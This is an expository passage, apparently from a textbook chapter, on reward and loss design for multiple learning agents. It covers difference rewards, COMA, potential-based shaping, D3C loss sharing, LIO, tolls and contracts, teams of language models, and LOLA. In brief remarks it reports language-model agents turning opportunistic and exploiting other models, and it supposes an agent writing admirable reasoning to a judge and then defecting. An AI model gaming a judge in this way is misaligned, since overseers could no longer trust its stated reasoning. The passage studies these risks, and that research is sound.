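Based on the ratios, the difference reward needed fewer than about 310 weeks in one version and 220 in the other. Separate tuning for each reward might have narrowed the gap between the shared and difference rewards, but it would not have helped the local reward, because a better learner would only come closer to the wrong behaviour. The difference reward also needs less communication than the shared one. An agent that knows the formula can calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night, whereas the shared reward depends on all seven nights.

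The calculation removes one agent and leaves everyone else's actions as they were. It takes little computation because it doesn't simulate how the others would have reacted, but it can mislead when they do react. In another experiment, each leader had two followers who always went on the same night. Wolpert and colleagues chose payoffs so that the team would get its worst possible result if the leaders maximised their own difference rewards. They then had a program look for agents whose choices were correlated, put them in groups of three and calculate the difference reward for each group as a whole. Performance jumped to the optimum soon after the regrouping at week 500. The researchers had fixed the group size at three, so the program did not have to find the right size itself.

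### The same comparison inside the loss

A designer can also give every agent the team's result as its reward and make the comparison in the loss. Foerster and colleagues do this in counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. During training, a network called a critic sees the whole state and every agent's action, and learns to estimate Q(s, u), the team's expected return after the joint action u. The weight on agent i's action in the policy-gradient loss is then

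Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, b)),

where the sum runs over the actions b open to agent i, and hᵢ is what the agent has observed so far. The subtracted term is the return the team could expect if agent i drew a new action from its policy while the others kept theirs. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, had proposed a reward of the same form, the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the team's average result over an agent's possible actions instead of its result under a fixed default.

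Suppose one of the overlapping agents in the ten-site example chooses between its current site and the empty one with equal probability. The team covers nine sites if the agent stays and ten if it moves, so the baseline is 9.5. Staying gets a weight of −0.5 and moving gets 0.5.

Like the baselines for a single learner, this one leaves the average update unchanged as long as the critic is accurate. Ten agents choosing among ten sites have ten billion joint actions, and the critic has to estimate the results of many that the team has never tried.

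Other methods simplify the critic's task by assuming something about how the agents' contributions combine. QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines them so that raising any agent's value never lowers the team's. This assumption rules out tasks where the better of two actions depends on what a teammate does. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that the assumption is hard to justify for language models that work together, because the effect of a message depends so much on its context.

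### Teammates that learn their own rewards

The difference reward depends on the task and the other agents' actions, but not on how well an agent can plan or learn. Sorg, Singh and Lewis's 2010 argument suggests that it should depend on that too. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extended the optimal reward problem to teams. The designer looks for the set of rewards, one per agent, that gives the team the best score on the shared evaluation. As with a single agent, the best set can never do worse than giving every agent the team's reward.

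They tested this with pairs of agents that could not communicate. Each agent had a correct model of the environment and planned by sampling possible futures, but it had to estimate its teammate's behaviour from past observations. Its reward was the team's reward plus a weighted recency feature, like the one that kept Sorg's bird moving to places it had not visited lately. The agents adjusted their weights while acting, using the gradient method for planners. In one version each agent learned its own weight, and in another both agents used the same one.

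In the Food-Shelter task, food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and a shelter breaks with probability 0.3 on each step. The team earns 1 for each item of food and loses reward while the shelter is broken, so ideally one agent gathers food and the other stays to repair the shelter. Pairs that learned separate weights did best, pairs that learned a common weight did slightly worse, and pairs that used the team's reward alone did far worse. This order held at every limit on computing time per decision, including the time spent learning the rewards.

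Although both agents started with the same reward, one typically learned a small positive weight and gathered food, while the other learned a small negative weight and stayed near the shelter. Liu and colleagues then added an action for standing still, which is useful only to the agent at the shelter. At one planning setting, food gatherers wasted 1,113 steps on this action with the team's reward, compared with 185 with learned rewards.

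In the other task, two agents had to corner a prey that ran from both of them. Learned rewards again beat the team's reward, but this time a common weight worked better than separate ones. Both agents had the same job, and one weight is easier to learn than two. So teammates can do better with rewards that differ from the shared goal, but giving each agent a different reward helps only if the agents need different roles.

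The advantage of learned rewards comes from the agents' limits. At the greatest planning depth in Food-Shelter, pairs given the team's reward divided the work at least as well as pairs given learned rewards. The experiments cover only two agents and one adjustable weight, on a feature that earlier work had shown to help planners that cannot look far ahead.

Urgun and Gungor search a much larger set of rewards by having a language model write them as programs, as Eureka does for a single agent. Each program gives every agent its own bonus on top of the team's reward. The system trains a new team with each program and ranks the programs by the team's reward alone, so larger bonuses alone do not raise a program's rank. The language model also receives measures of how unequal the bonuses were, whether the agents received them at the same moments, and how strongly the agents' actions depended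 on each other. In four Overcooked kitchens, teams trained this way delivered more meals than teams trained with the simulation's default reward. The gains were largest where the agents kept getting in each other's way.

### Shaping and the choice of equilibrium

That search does not prevent a bonus from changing which joint behaviour is best for the agents. By contrast, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria. If all agents but one keep the same policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where shaping changes its return by the same amount whatever it does. Its best replies therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria, however many agents receive shaping.

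A single learner with enough experience reaches an optimal policy with or without shaping. With several learners, there may be many equilibria, some much better than others, and shaping can affect which one they reach.

Devlin and Kudenko show this with a small game for two agents. One agent first chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, each agent picks a or b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. The game has three equilibria: taking the safe option, matching on a, and matching on b. If the agents match with probability p, the average reward from the risky option is 20p − 10, which is higher than 9 only if they match more than 95% of the time. Agents that have not yet learned to match will get about 0 from the risky option and may give it up too early.

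Pairs of Q-learners were trained 100 times with each of several rewards. The good potential was high for the state the learners reached by matching, and the bad potential was high for the state they reached by failing to match.

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match in 72% of runs |
| Good potential | To match in every run |
| Bad potential | To take the safe option in every run |
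| Bonus of 30 for failing to match, not potential-based | To take the risky option and fail to match |

Wiewiora's result that shaping acts like a set of starting estimates still holds with several learners, which helps explain the table. The bad potential is equivalent to an initial belief that failing to match is worth 15, when its actual reward is −10. By the time the agents have corrected this belief, they have learned to avoid the risky option. They still end up in an equilibrium of the original game, as the theorem requires, but it is the worst of the three. The bonus of 30 changes the game itself, because failing to match now earns a higher reward than matching.

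The badly shaped agents settled on a worse result than the unshaped ones, but they did so sooner, after about 10,000 episodes instead of 29,000. A designer who judged the shaping by learning speed would therefore have kept it. With a single learner, a poor potential slows learning instead.

To design the good potential, one had to know which outcome was best. In 2014, Tumer and co-workers removed this requirement by using the term that the difference reward subtracts as the potential. The designer then needs no special knowledge of the task, and the equilibria stay the same.

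### Teams of language models

Developers now train language models to work in teams, where an agent's actions include the messages it sends. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, train several copies of one model to work at the same time, with no assigned roles. Each copy decides when to send messages and when to read them. Every agent receives the same reward,

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × the fraction of the team's token allowance used),

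where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The team is paid for its best answer, and a success always earns more than a failure, however many tokens it takes.

Jha and colleagues considered rewarding the team for the sum or average of its agents' results instead of the best one. A sum would reward a team more simply for being large, and the loss would give large teams extra weight. An average would give a team of four only 0.25 if one agent found the answer and 1 if all four did, so the agents would learn to solve the problem separately and argue until they agreed. If the reward depends on the best answer, a second correct answer adds nothing, so the other agents can try other approaches or help the agent closest to solving the problem.

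The loss is a version of GRPO that compares teams. Eight teams attempt each problem, and every token a member writes gets the team's advantage. An agent that contributed nothing to a winning team is therefore reinforced along with the rest. Jha and colleagues rely on the comparison between teams to correct this over time, since the advantages for behaviour equally common in winning and losing teams cancel out.

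In one task, each of four agents knows one number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four in order. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams whose agents were each rewarded only for submitting a correct list themselves. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so the individually rewarded agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers, and many stopped sending their own. The individual rewards created a social dilemma even though the agents had the same designer and started as copies of the same model.

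A difference reward would not improve on the shared reward in this task. A list is complete only if it includes every agent's number, so removing any agent from a successful team would lower the team's reward to 0. Each agent's difference reward would therefore equal the full team reward.

In another task, the agents searched a branching maze of 391 rooms for an exit. Individual rewards worked about as well as the shared reward, because any agent could reach the exit alone and reports from teammates helped it do so. Without messages, teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 19 percentage points less often, and their members explored many more of the same rooms.

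Running more agents raises the chance of success even if they never help each other, so Jha and colleagues also compared their teams with independent agents trained under the same budgets. With six agents, the communicating teams found the exit about seven percentage points more often than the independent agents. With four agents, the number used in training, the advantage was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the number task, teams of 16 mostly failed. The study used small models and one training run per condition, so repeating it could change some of these results.

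Other researchers try to give each agent or message its own credit, partly to stop agents from relying on their teammates' work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* estimates what the team would have achieved without an agent's contribution. Removing a message changes everything the other agents write afterwards, so the method uses approximations that require generating little or no extra text. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), the method is defined only for a chain of two agents, where it prompts the later agent again without the earlier one's message.

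*The Trace Is the State* uses a more computationally intensive method called C3. It returns to a point in the team's transcript, samples alternatives to what the agent wrote there, and lets the team continue from each one to the end. The final rewards show how good each alternative was, taking into account teammates' reactions, which the difference reward in the bar experiments did not. But with 20 messages of equal length and four alternatives for each, the continuations would contain about 40 times as much text as the original attempt. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists C3 as the only method in its selection that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages, and gives this growing amount of computation as C3's main limitation.

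## Learners with conflicting rewards

Agents that work for different people do not share a score the way a team does, because each agent's reward represents something its owner wants. As the prisoner's dilemma showed, better learning does not help such agents, so researchers have looked for ways to change the rewards.

### Four drivers and a shortcut

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) describes four drivers who all want to get from S to E quickly. They can go through A or through B. Two drivers take each route, and everyone arrives in 65 minutes. When a shortcut opens from A to B, all four drivers take it, and the trip then takes 80 minutes. The following road times produce these totals.

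| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| S to A | 10 × the number of drivers on it |
| A to E | 45 |
| S to B | 45 |
| B to E | 10 × the number of drivers on it |
| A to B (the shortcut) | 0 |

Without the shortcut, each driver needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. When it opens, a driver on the A route can switch to it and arrive in 20 + 0 + 30 = 50 minutes. The other drivers have the same incentive, and once all four have switched, the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back alone to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody gains by changing alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, although all four would be better off without the shortcut. Traffic researchers call this Braess's paradox.

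The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. Here it is (4 × 80) / (4 × 65) = 80/65, or about 1.23. A value of 1 would mean that the worst equilibrium was as good as perfect coordination. Garrido-Merchán recommends calculating it before concluding that the learning algorithm is at fault. If the total cost under independent learners is exactly this many times the total cost under a central planner, the learners have learned the behavior that their rewards encourage.

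Some games have a known upper limit on the price. Let C(a) be the total cost when the agents make the joint choice a, and suppose that for any two joint choices a and a*,

Σ costᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(a*) + μC(a), with λ > 0 and μ < 1.

The left side adds up the loss each agent would incur if it alone switched from a to a*. At an equilibrium a, no agent gains by switching, so C(a) is at most the left side. Rearranging gives C(a)/C(a*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ). With λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, the limit is 4/3, which is the highest possible ratio for road networks with very many drivers and delays that grow linearly with traffic. According to Garrido-Merchán, a limit proved this way also applies to the average result of independent learners that never converge, as long as each does about as well in the long run as it would have with its best single action.

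The ratio changes if the same amount is added to every driver's travel time. If the four drivers also had a 100-minute drive before reaching S, the ratio would fall to 180/165 ≈ 1.09, though the shortcut would still add 15 minutes to each driver's trip.

It can also be far higher than in the road example. In one version of another game by Gemp and colleagues, two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1. The first agent's loss is x₁² + 1/(x₂² + 0.1), and the second agent's is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Whatever the other agent does, each minimizes its own loss by choosing 0, so both end up with a loss of 10. If both chose about 0.95, each would have a loss of 1.9. An agent that could predict how the other learns would still choose 0, so the remedy has to change the agents' loss functions.

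### Sharing losses

D3C lets agents change what they want during training. An agent's loss here is its cost, or its reward with the sign reversed. A matrix A with one row and one column per agent determines who bears each loss. Row i divides agent i's loss among all the agents, so its entries are never negative and add up to 1. Agent i then trains on the loss in column i:

f̃ᵢ = A₁ᵢf₁ + A₂ᵢf₂ + … + Aₙᵢfₙ

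Suppose two agents have losses of 10 and 20, and the rows of the mixing matrix are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). The first agent trains on 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 15, and the second on 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 15. The total is still 30 because each row sums to 1. Mixing therefore lowers the total only if the agents' behaviour improves.

In the experiments, agents usually start with a weight of 0.99 on their own loss. If each of the n agents instead gave every agent's loss a weight of 1/n, they would all minimise the group's average loss and act as a team.

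Agent i controls row i, which sets how much its loss counts for the other agents, but not column i, which sets how much their losses count for it. Gemp and colleagues compare this to stealing, since an agent with a positive loss passes part of it to others who cannot refuse. They also tried letting each agent choose whose losses to take on, but this made little progress in the prisoner's dilemma.

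### Estimating the price along the way

Ideally, the agents would choose the matrix that minimises the price of anarchy. Calculating the price requires finding the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, which is intractable in most large games. Gemp and colleagues therefore look only at the short stretch between the agents' current strategies and their strategies after the next learning step, of size Δt. Applying the inequality above to this stretch, they prove that for smooth, positive losses and small steps, the local price is approximately at most the largest value, over all agents, of

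1 + Δt × max[0, d(log f̃ᵢ)/dt + ‖∇f̃ᵢ‖² / (μ̄f̃ᵢ)].

The gradient ∇f̃ᵢ is taken with respect to agent i's own strategy, and μ̄ is a constant the designer chooses. If μ̄ is large, the second term nearly disappears, leaving the proportional rise in the agent's mixed loss. For a driver whose mixed loss rises from 65 to 66 minutes in one step, the value is about 66/65 ≈ 1.015. If no agent's loss rises, the limit is 1.

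Each agent adjusts its own row to reduce its own value. In practice, Gemp and colleagues drop the logarithm so that the method also works with negative losses, and they replace the second term with a constant ε. With ε = 0, an agent changes its row only when its mixed loss rises. This resembles win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for repeated games where a player repeats a choice if it worked and changes it otherwise.

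The local price can be 1 even at a bad equilibrium. Once all four drivers take the shortcut, their travel times no longer change, so they get no signal that they could save 15 minutes. They have to adjust their rows earlier, while growing traffic is still making their trips longer.

A reinforcement learner usually cannot calculate how its row affects everyone's learning, so it uses trial and error:

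1. It makes a small random change to its row.
2. It trains on the mixed rewards for a while (5 to 10 training steps in Coins and Cleanup, two of the test games).
3. It compares its average return with the average from the previous trial.
4. If the return fell, it moves its original row in the opposite direction to the random change. Otherwise it goes back to the original row.

The agents have to tell each other their rewards but not their policies. The size of the move in the last step is proportional to max[0, fall in return / length of trial + ε]. In Coins and Cleanup, Gemp and colleagues set ε to 100, so an agent moved against its random change unless its return had risen by more than 100 per training step. Nearly every trial would then have led to a move, and the move would have been larger after a fall in return. The rule of changing only after a loss therefore describes the theory better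 than it describes these two experiments.

### From roads to rivers

With the shortcut open, drivers who learned by ordinary gradient descent ended up with 80-minute trips. D3C drivers came close to the best total travel time on average over 1,000 runs. They also had shorter trips, on average, in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

In Gemp and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, players choose how far to cooperate with each opponent. With two players, the first player's loss is x₁² + (x₂ − 1)², where 0 means defection. Selfish players both choose 0 and lose 1 each. If both choose 0.5, they lose only 0.5 each, so the price of anarchy is 2. D3C reached the best outcome with two players and with ten, but the price of anarchy with ten is only 10/9, so there was little to gain. Gemp and colleagues also report a price of anarchy of 10 for another ten-player version,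 but that version only replaces the 1 in the loss with 1/9, which rescales every loss equally and leaves the price of anarchy at 10/9.

In the game Coins, two agents collect coins of two types on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is of the other agent's type, the other agent loses 2. D3C agents came close to the returns of agents trained to maximise their combined return. In one run, the D3C agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a time, then cooperated again. Each agent's weight on its own reward rose sharply during this lapse. Similar swings occurred with various settings.

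In Cleanup, five agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. D3C raised both the group's total reward and the agents' individual rewards above those of A2C alone. Agents trained directly on the group's total always split into three that ate and two that only cleaned, whereas D3C agents took turns and all earned some reward.

Gemp and colleagues also show that sharing does not guarantee the best outcome. In a game with two stable outcomes, agents that already shared everything equally settled on the worse outcome in three of seven random starts.

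### Weights, guilt and envy

A designer can also choose the weights in advance. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. According to Gemp and colleagues, each agent's weight on its own reward fell from 0.76 to 0.2 during training, while its weight on each teammate's reward rose from 0.06 to 0.2. In 2020, McKee and colleagues gave agents different fixed preferences about others' rewards and found that mixed populations did better than uniform ones.

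*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes et al., 2018) uses the differences between agents' rewards instead. Each agent's reward is reduced by α times the average amount by which others are ahead of it, and by β times the average amount by which others are behind. The first penalty acts like envy and the second like guilt. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agents compare running averages of their rewards. In Cleanup, guilt led agents to do their share of the cleaning. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, envy led agents to punish those that took too much.

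*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a third kind of preference from economics. An agent gives a weight of 1 − κ to its own reward and κ to the reward it would get if everyone acted as it does. The study computes the best choices under this preference and fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate them, without reinforcement learning.

The table applies the three preferences to a prisoner's dilemma in which each learner gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

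| Preference | Cooperating is the best reply to cooperation if | Cooperating is the best reply to defection if |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w on the other's reward, 1 − w on one's own | w > 0.4 | w > 0.2 |
| Guilt β and envy α | β > 0.4 | Never |
| Weight κ on what would happen if both did the same | κ > 0.5 | κ > 0.33 |

With w = 0.5, for example, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2.5 instead of 5, while cooperating is still worth 3. Two agents with this weight always cooperate. Two agents with β = 0.5 may still get stuck in mutual defection, because an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 minus a penalty for envy. But an agent with w = 0.5 also cooperates with a selfish opponent, so it gets 0 and the opponent gets 5. An agent with the guilt and envy penalties would defect and get 1.

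Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, searched for such preferences instead of choosing them. A small network computed an extra reward for each agent from all the agents' recent rewards. The agents learned their policies from the combined reward, while an evolutionary algorithm slowly improved the networks. Cooperation emerged when all the agents in a group shared a reward network and the algorithm scored it by the group's result. It also emerged when cooperative agents played mainly with each other. If agents met at random and the algorithm scored each one's reward network separately, selfish agents could profit from the cooperative ones.

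### Payments and tolls

Agents can also reward each other. Lupu and Precup (2020) added an action that gives another agent a reward of 1. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang et al., 2020) introduced LIO, a method in which agents learn how much reward to give. Each agent has a second network that takes the others' actions as input and outputs the reward to give them. The agent trains this network to increase its own original reward, taking into account how the rewards it gives will change the others' next update. A penalty discourages giving large rewards.

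LIO agents came close to the best total reward in a small version of Cleanup and divided the work between them. Yang and colleagues reported that ordinary learners failed in this version, but Gemp and colleagues found that A2C reached the best total without agents rewarding each other. Results from this version are therefore weak evidence about whether such rewards help. LIO also needs access to every other agent's policy, which rival owners are unlikely to give.

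A selfish agent may reward another for cooperating without cooperating itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first agent promises to give the second 1.1 of its own reward whenever the second cooperates. The first agent still does best by defecting. Against a defector, the second now gets 1.1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The first agent ends up with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9. Both do better than under mutual defection, but their total is 5, while mutual cooperation would give 6.

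A binding contract could do better. If an agent that defects against a cooperator must transfer 2.5 of its reward to the cooperator, the defector gets 2.5 instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 0. Each agent then does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither has to transfer anything. The contract works only if somebody can enforce it.

Economists call designing such rules mechanism design. Garrido-Merchán describes it as reward design in reverse, where the designer starts from the desired behaviour and works out the payments that would produce it. On the four-driver network, a toll worth 16 minutes would be enough to keep drivers off the shortcut. From an even split, a driver who switched to the shortcut would save 15 minutes but pay a toll worth 16. If all four were already using it, each would face an 80-minute trip plus the toll, and could reduce that total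 from 96 to 85 by leaving. The trip would go back to 65 minutes, and nobody would pay the toll.

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an authority needs good information to set a price on harm, and the power to collect payment. They contrast this with issuing a fixed number of tradable permits, each allowing one unit of harm. Trading then sets the price, but somebody still has to choose the number of permits.

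### Four properties that conflict

A training reward is only a number, so a designer who owns all the agents can add as much as necessary. If the agents have different owners and the rewards are money, somebody has to pay for any extra. Gemp and colleagues object that in LIO and some similar methods, agents create the reward they give away.

They explain the difficulty with a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite published in 1983. As Gemp and colleagues state it, no mechanism can have all of these properties:

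- Efficiency: the agents reach the best total result.
- Budget balance: the payments add up to zero.
- Individual rationality: every agent is willing to take part.
- Incentive compatibility: the behaviour that the mechanism relies on is a Nash equilibrium.

The original theorem is about a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. Suppose it is worth 6 to the seller and 10 to the buyer. Each of the following rules lacks at least one of the properties.

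| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller gets | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's payment depends only on the other's stated value | 6 | 10 | Somebody else has to supply 4 |
| Each side pays for the harm it does to the other | 6 | 0 | The seller loses 6 and would refuse to take part |
| They split the difference between their stated values | 8 | 8 | A buyer who claims a value of 8 pays only 7 |
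| The price is always 8 | 8 | 8 | A seller at 5 and a buyer at 7 would not trade, though both could gain |

The second rule is a standard form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, and its payments use the same comparison as the difference reward. Ng and colleagues note that the rule guarantees willing participation only when no agent can place a negative value on an outcome. That guarantee does not apply here because the seller places a negative value on an outcome.

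The theorem relies on private information, so it does not rule out the contract for the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents know all the rewards. Gemp and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a general method can have the four properties only approximately. D3C guarantees only budget balance. It pursues efficiency through the local price and encourages participation by starting the agents almost entirely selfish, with an optional penalty for becoming less selfish. Under narrow conditions, its agents provably reach an equilibrium of the game with mixed losses rather than of the original game.

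### Cheating and opting out

D3C relies on agents to train on the losses they receive. Suppose one agent in the prisoner's dilemma cheats by training only on its original reward, even though it passes half of that reward to the other agent. The other agent trains on its own full reward plus the half it receives. The cheating agent defects. The other then gets 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for cooperating and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for defecting, so it cooperates. On the original rewards, the cheating agent scores 5 and the other scores 0.

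Gemp and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for their version of the prisoner's dilemma. If three players all defect, each loses 2. If one always defects and the other two share their losses, the sharers lose 1.5 each and the defector loses 2.5. The defector could reduce its loss to 1.33 by joining them. Players choose separately how to treat each opponent, so the sharers can cooperate with each other and still defect against the third. In Cleanup, by contrast, a clean river makes apples grow for everyone, including agents that never clean.

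Joining may leave some agents worse off even when everyone follows the rules. Gemp and colleagues describe a game where the first agent's loss is x₁² and the second agent's is x₂² − 1.1x₁². Without sharing, both agents choose 0 and have a loss of 0. With D3C, the first agent had a loss of 1.08 and the second had a loss of −1.16, which is a gain. Gemp and colleagues present this as a strength because minimising the total loss would have increased the first agent's loss without limit, but the first agent would still have done better by staying out.

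D3C agents use their mixed loss to evaluate each change to their rows. When Gemp and colleagues had agents use their original loss instead, the method worked for two players in the prisoner's dilemma but failed for three, five and ten.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much when private, self-interested developers build the agents independently. A developer who makes an agent more generous is worse off if other agents exploit it.

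### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models do not reliably avoid social dilemmas on their own. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents fished a shared lake, grazed common pastures or managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Newer, more capable models may do better. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that nobody had yet really transferred learned payments and similar methods from small reinforcement learners to language-model agents.

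In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models start out inclined to cooperate but become opportunistic when reinforcement learning trains each one on its own reward. The trained agents could exploit even advanced models. The shift to opportunism matches earlier results with small networks, so starting out cooperative does not seem to prevent it. Piche and colleagues got higher joint rewards in three two-player dilemmas by changing the learning algorithm to account for the other agent's learning.

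Other researchers add a moral term to the reward. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compares two versions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One, from work by Tennant and colleagues, adds a judgement of each action to the game reward. The other adds a judgement of the agent's reasoning:

R = R_game + 0.5 × R_reasoning

A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the reasoning from 0 to 4. If this score entered the reward unscaled, it could add at most 2. With the rewards in the table above, an agent also gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so only the largest possible difference in scores would offset this gain. An agent might also learn to write admirable reasoning and then defect. The judge therefore checks whether the reasoning supports the action and penalises attempts to game the score, but nobody has checked its scores against human moral judgements.

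*CoopEval* (2026) instead changes the rules of the game and leaves the agents' goals alone, on the grounds that training models to be kinder may not withstand real incentives and growing capabilities. It tests six language models in four social dilemmas with four families of mechanisms. In one family, mediation, agents can let a third party act for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both agents if both sign up, but defect on behalf of an agent that signs up alone. An agent that signs up then gets 3 if the other does too and at least 1 if it does not, so even a purely selfish agent never does worse by signing up.

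## Losses for learners that adapt to one another

Payments, tolls and shared losses change what the agents are trained to achieve. A designer can instead keep the rewards the same and change the loss so that each agent's updates account for the others' learning. This can help even when the agents have nothing to gain from cooperating, because gradient descent fails with two learners in ways that it cannot with one.

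### Two learners that go in circles

Suppose one agent chooses a number x and has the loss xy, while another chooses y and has the loss −xy. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. The first agent's gradient is y and the second's is −x, so if both take steps of size 0.1 at the same time,

x ← x − 0.1y and y ← y + 0.1x.

Each step moves the learners from (x, y) to (x − 0.1y, y + 0.1x). Starting from (1, 0), they move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). They circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) about once every 63 steps and drift away from it. Their squared distance from the equilibrium after a step is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²), so in 100 steps the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64. Smaller steps slow the drift but never reverse it. With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the factor is about 1.05.

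A single learner that takes small enough steps cannot circle like this, because every step lowers its loss and so it never returns to an earlier point. The two agents can circle because they are not descending any single function. Such a function would need y as its derivative with respect to x and −x as its derivative with respect to y. Differentiating the first with respect to y gives 1, and differentiating the second with respect to x gives −1, but for a smooth function these must be equal.

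Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues point out in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) that without a single objective, progress has no obvious measure. Here the first agent's loss keeps rising and falling as the agents circle, so a falling loss does not mean they are getting closer to the equilibrium. Matching pennies has essentially the same structure.

### Separating descent from rotation

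Balduzzi and colleagues collect all the agents' gradients in one vector ξ and form the matrix H of its derivatives, which shows how each agent's gradient changes when any agent's parameters change. Every such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

S = (H + Hᵀ)/2 and A = (H − Hᵀ)/2.

If A is zero everywhere, the agents jointly descend one function, as teammates with a shared loss do. If S is zero everywhere, infinitesimally small steps leave the length of ξ unchanged, so the agents never settle unless they start at an equilibrium. In the xy game, S is zero everywhere and the length of ξ is the distance from the equilibrium, so the agents move in a circle. Most games combine the two parts. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) compares the rotating part to mechanical systems that conserve energy.

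The corrected update replaces ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the xy game, Aᵀξ is (x, y), which points directly away from the equilibrium, so a descent step along it moves the agents inwards. With λ = 1 and steps of 0.1, the distance falls to about 1/20,000 of its starting value in 100 steps. The correction costs about two extra backward passes through the agents' networks, because the program can compute Aᵀξ without ever storing A.

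The correction also helps when rotation is strong but not total. With losses of ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, ordinary gradient descent converges only if the step size is below about 0.02. In tests by Balduzzi and colleagues, it converged very slowly with a step size of 0.01 and diverged at 0.032. The corrected update converged faster at 0.01, still converged at 0.032, and began to overshoot only at 0.1.

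A correction with the wrong sign can lead agents to an unstable equilibrium. If the losses are −0.05x² − xy and −0.05y² + xy, each agent's loss is at its highest when both numbers are 0, given the other's choice. Ordinary descent moves away from this point, but the corrected update with λ = 1 converges to it. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore choose the sign of λ at each step by testing whether the agents are near a stable or unstable equilibrium. They do not analyse points that are stable in some directions and unstable in others.

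The correction is meant to make learning converge, even if it makes an agent act against its own interest. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the agents already converge to mutual defection without it. If they cooperate with probabilities p and q, the rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used earlier give the first agent an average of 1 − p + 4q − pq. Both agents are descending the single function p + q + pq, which is lowest when both always defect. The matrix A is therefore zero, and the corrected update is the same as the ordinary one.

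### Differentiating through the other agent's update

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method whose loss leads an agent to choose its update partly for its effect on what the other agent will learn next. This approach is now called opponent shaping.

Let V¹(θ¹, θ²) and V²(θ¹, θ²) be the two agents' expected returns, given their policy parameters. An ordinary learner follows the gradient of V¹ with respect to θ¹ and treats θ² as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise

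V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

is the step it expects the other agent to take. For a small step, this is approximately

V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).

The expected step Δθ² depends on θ¹, because the first agent's policy helps determine what the second agent finds worth learning. Differentiating through that step gives the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ[∇₁V¹ + η(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²].

In the extra term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much the first agent would gain from a change in the second agent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² describes how the first agent can influence the direction of that change. Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term that arises because ∇₂V¹ depends on θ¹.

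In the xy game, the extra term equals the correction of Balduzzi and colleagues with λ = η, so two LOLA agents spiral inward to the equilibrium. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the term equals −η(4 − p) and makes the agent defect sooner. The other agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so an agent that defects weakens the other's incentive to defect.

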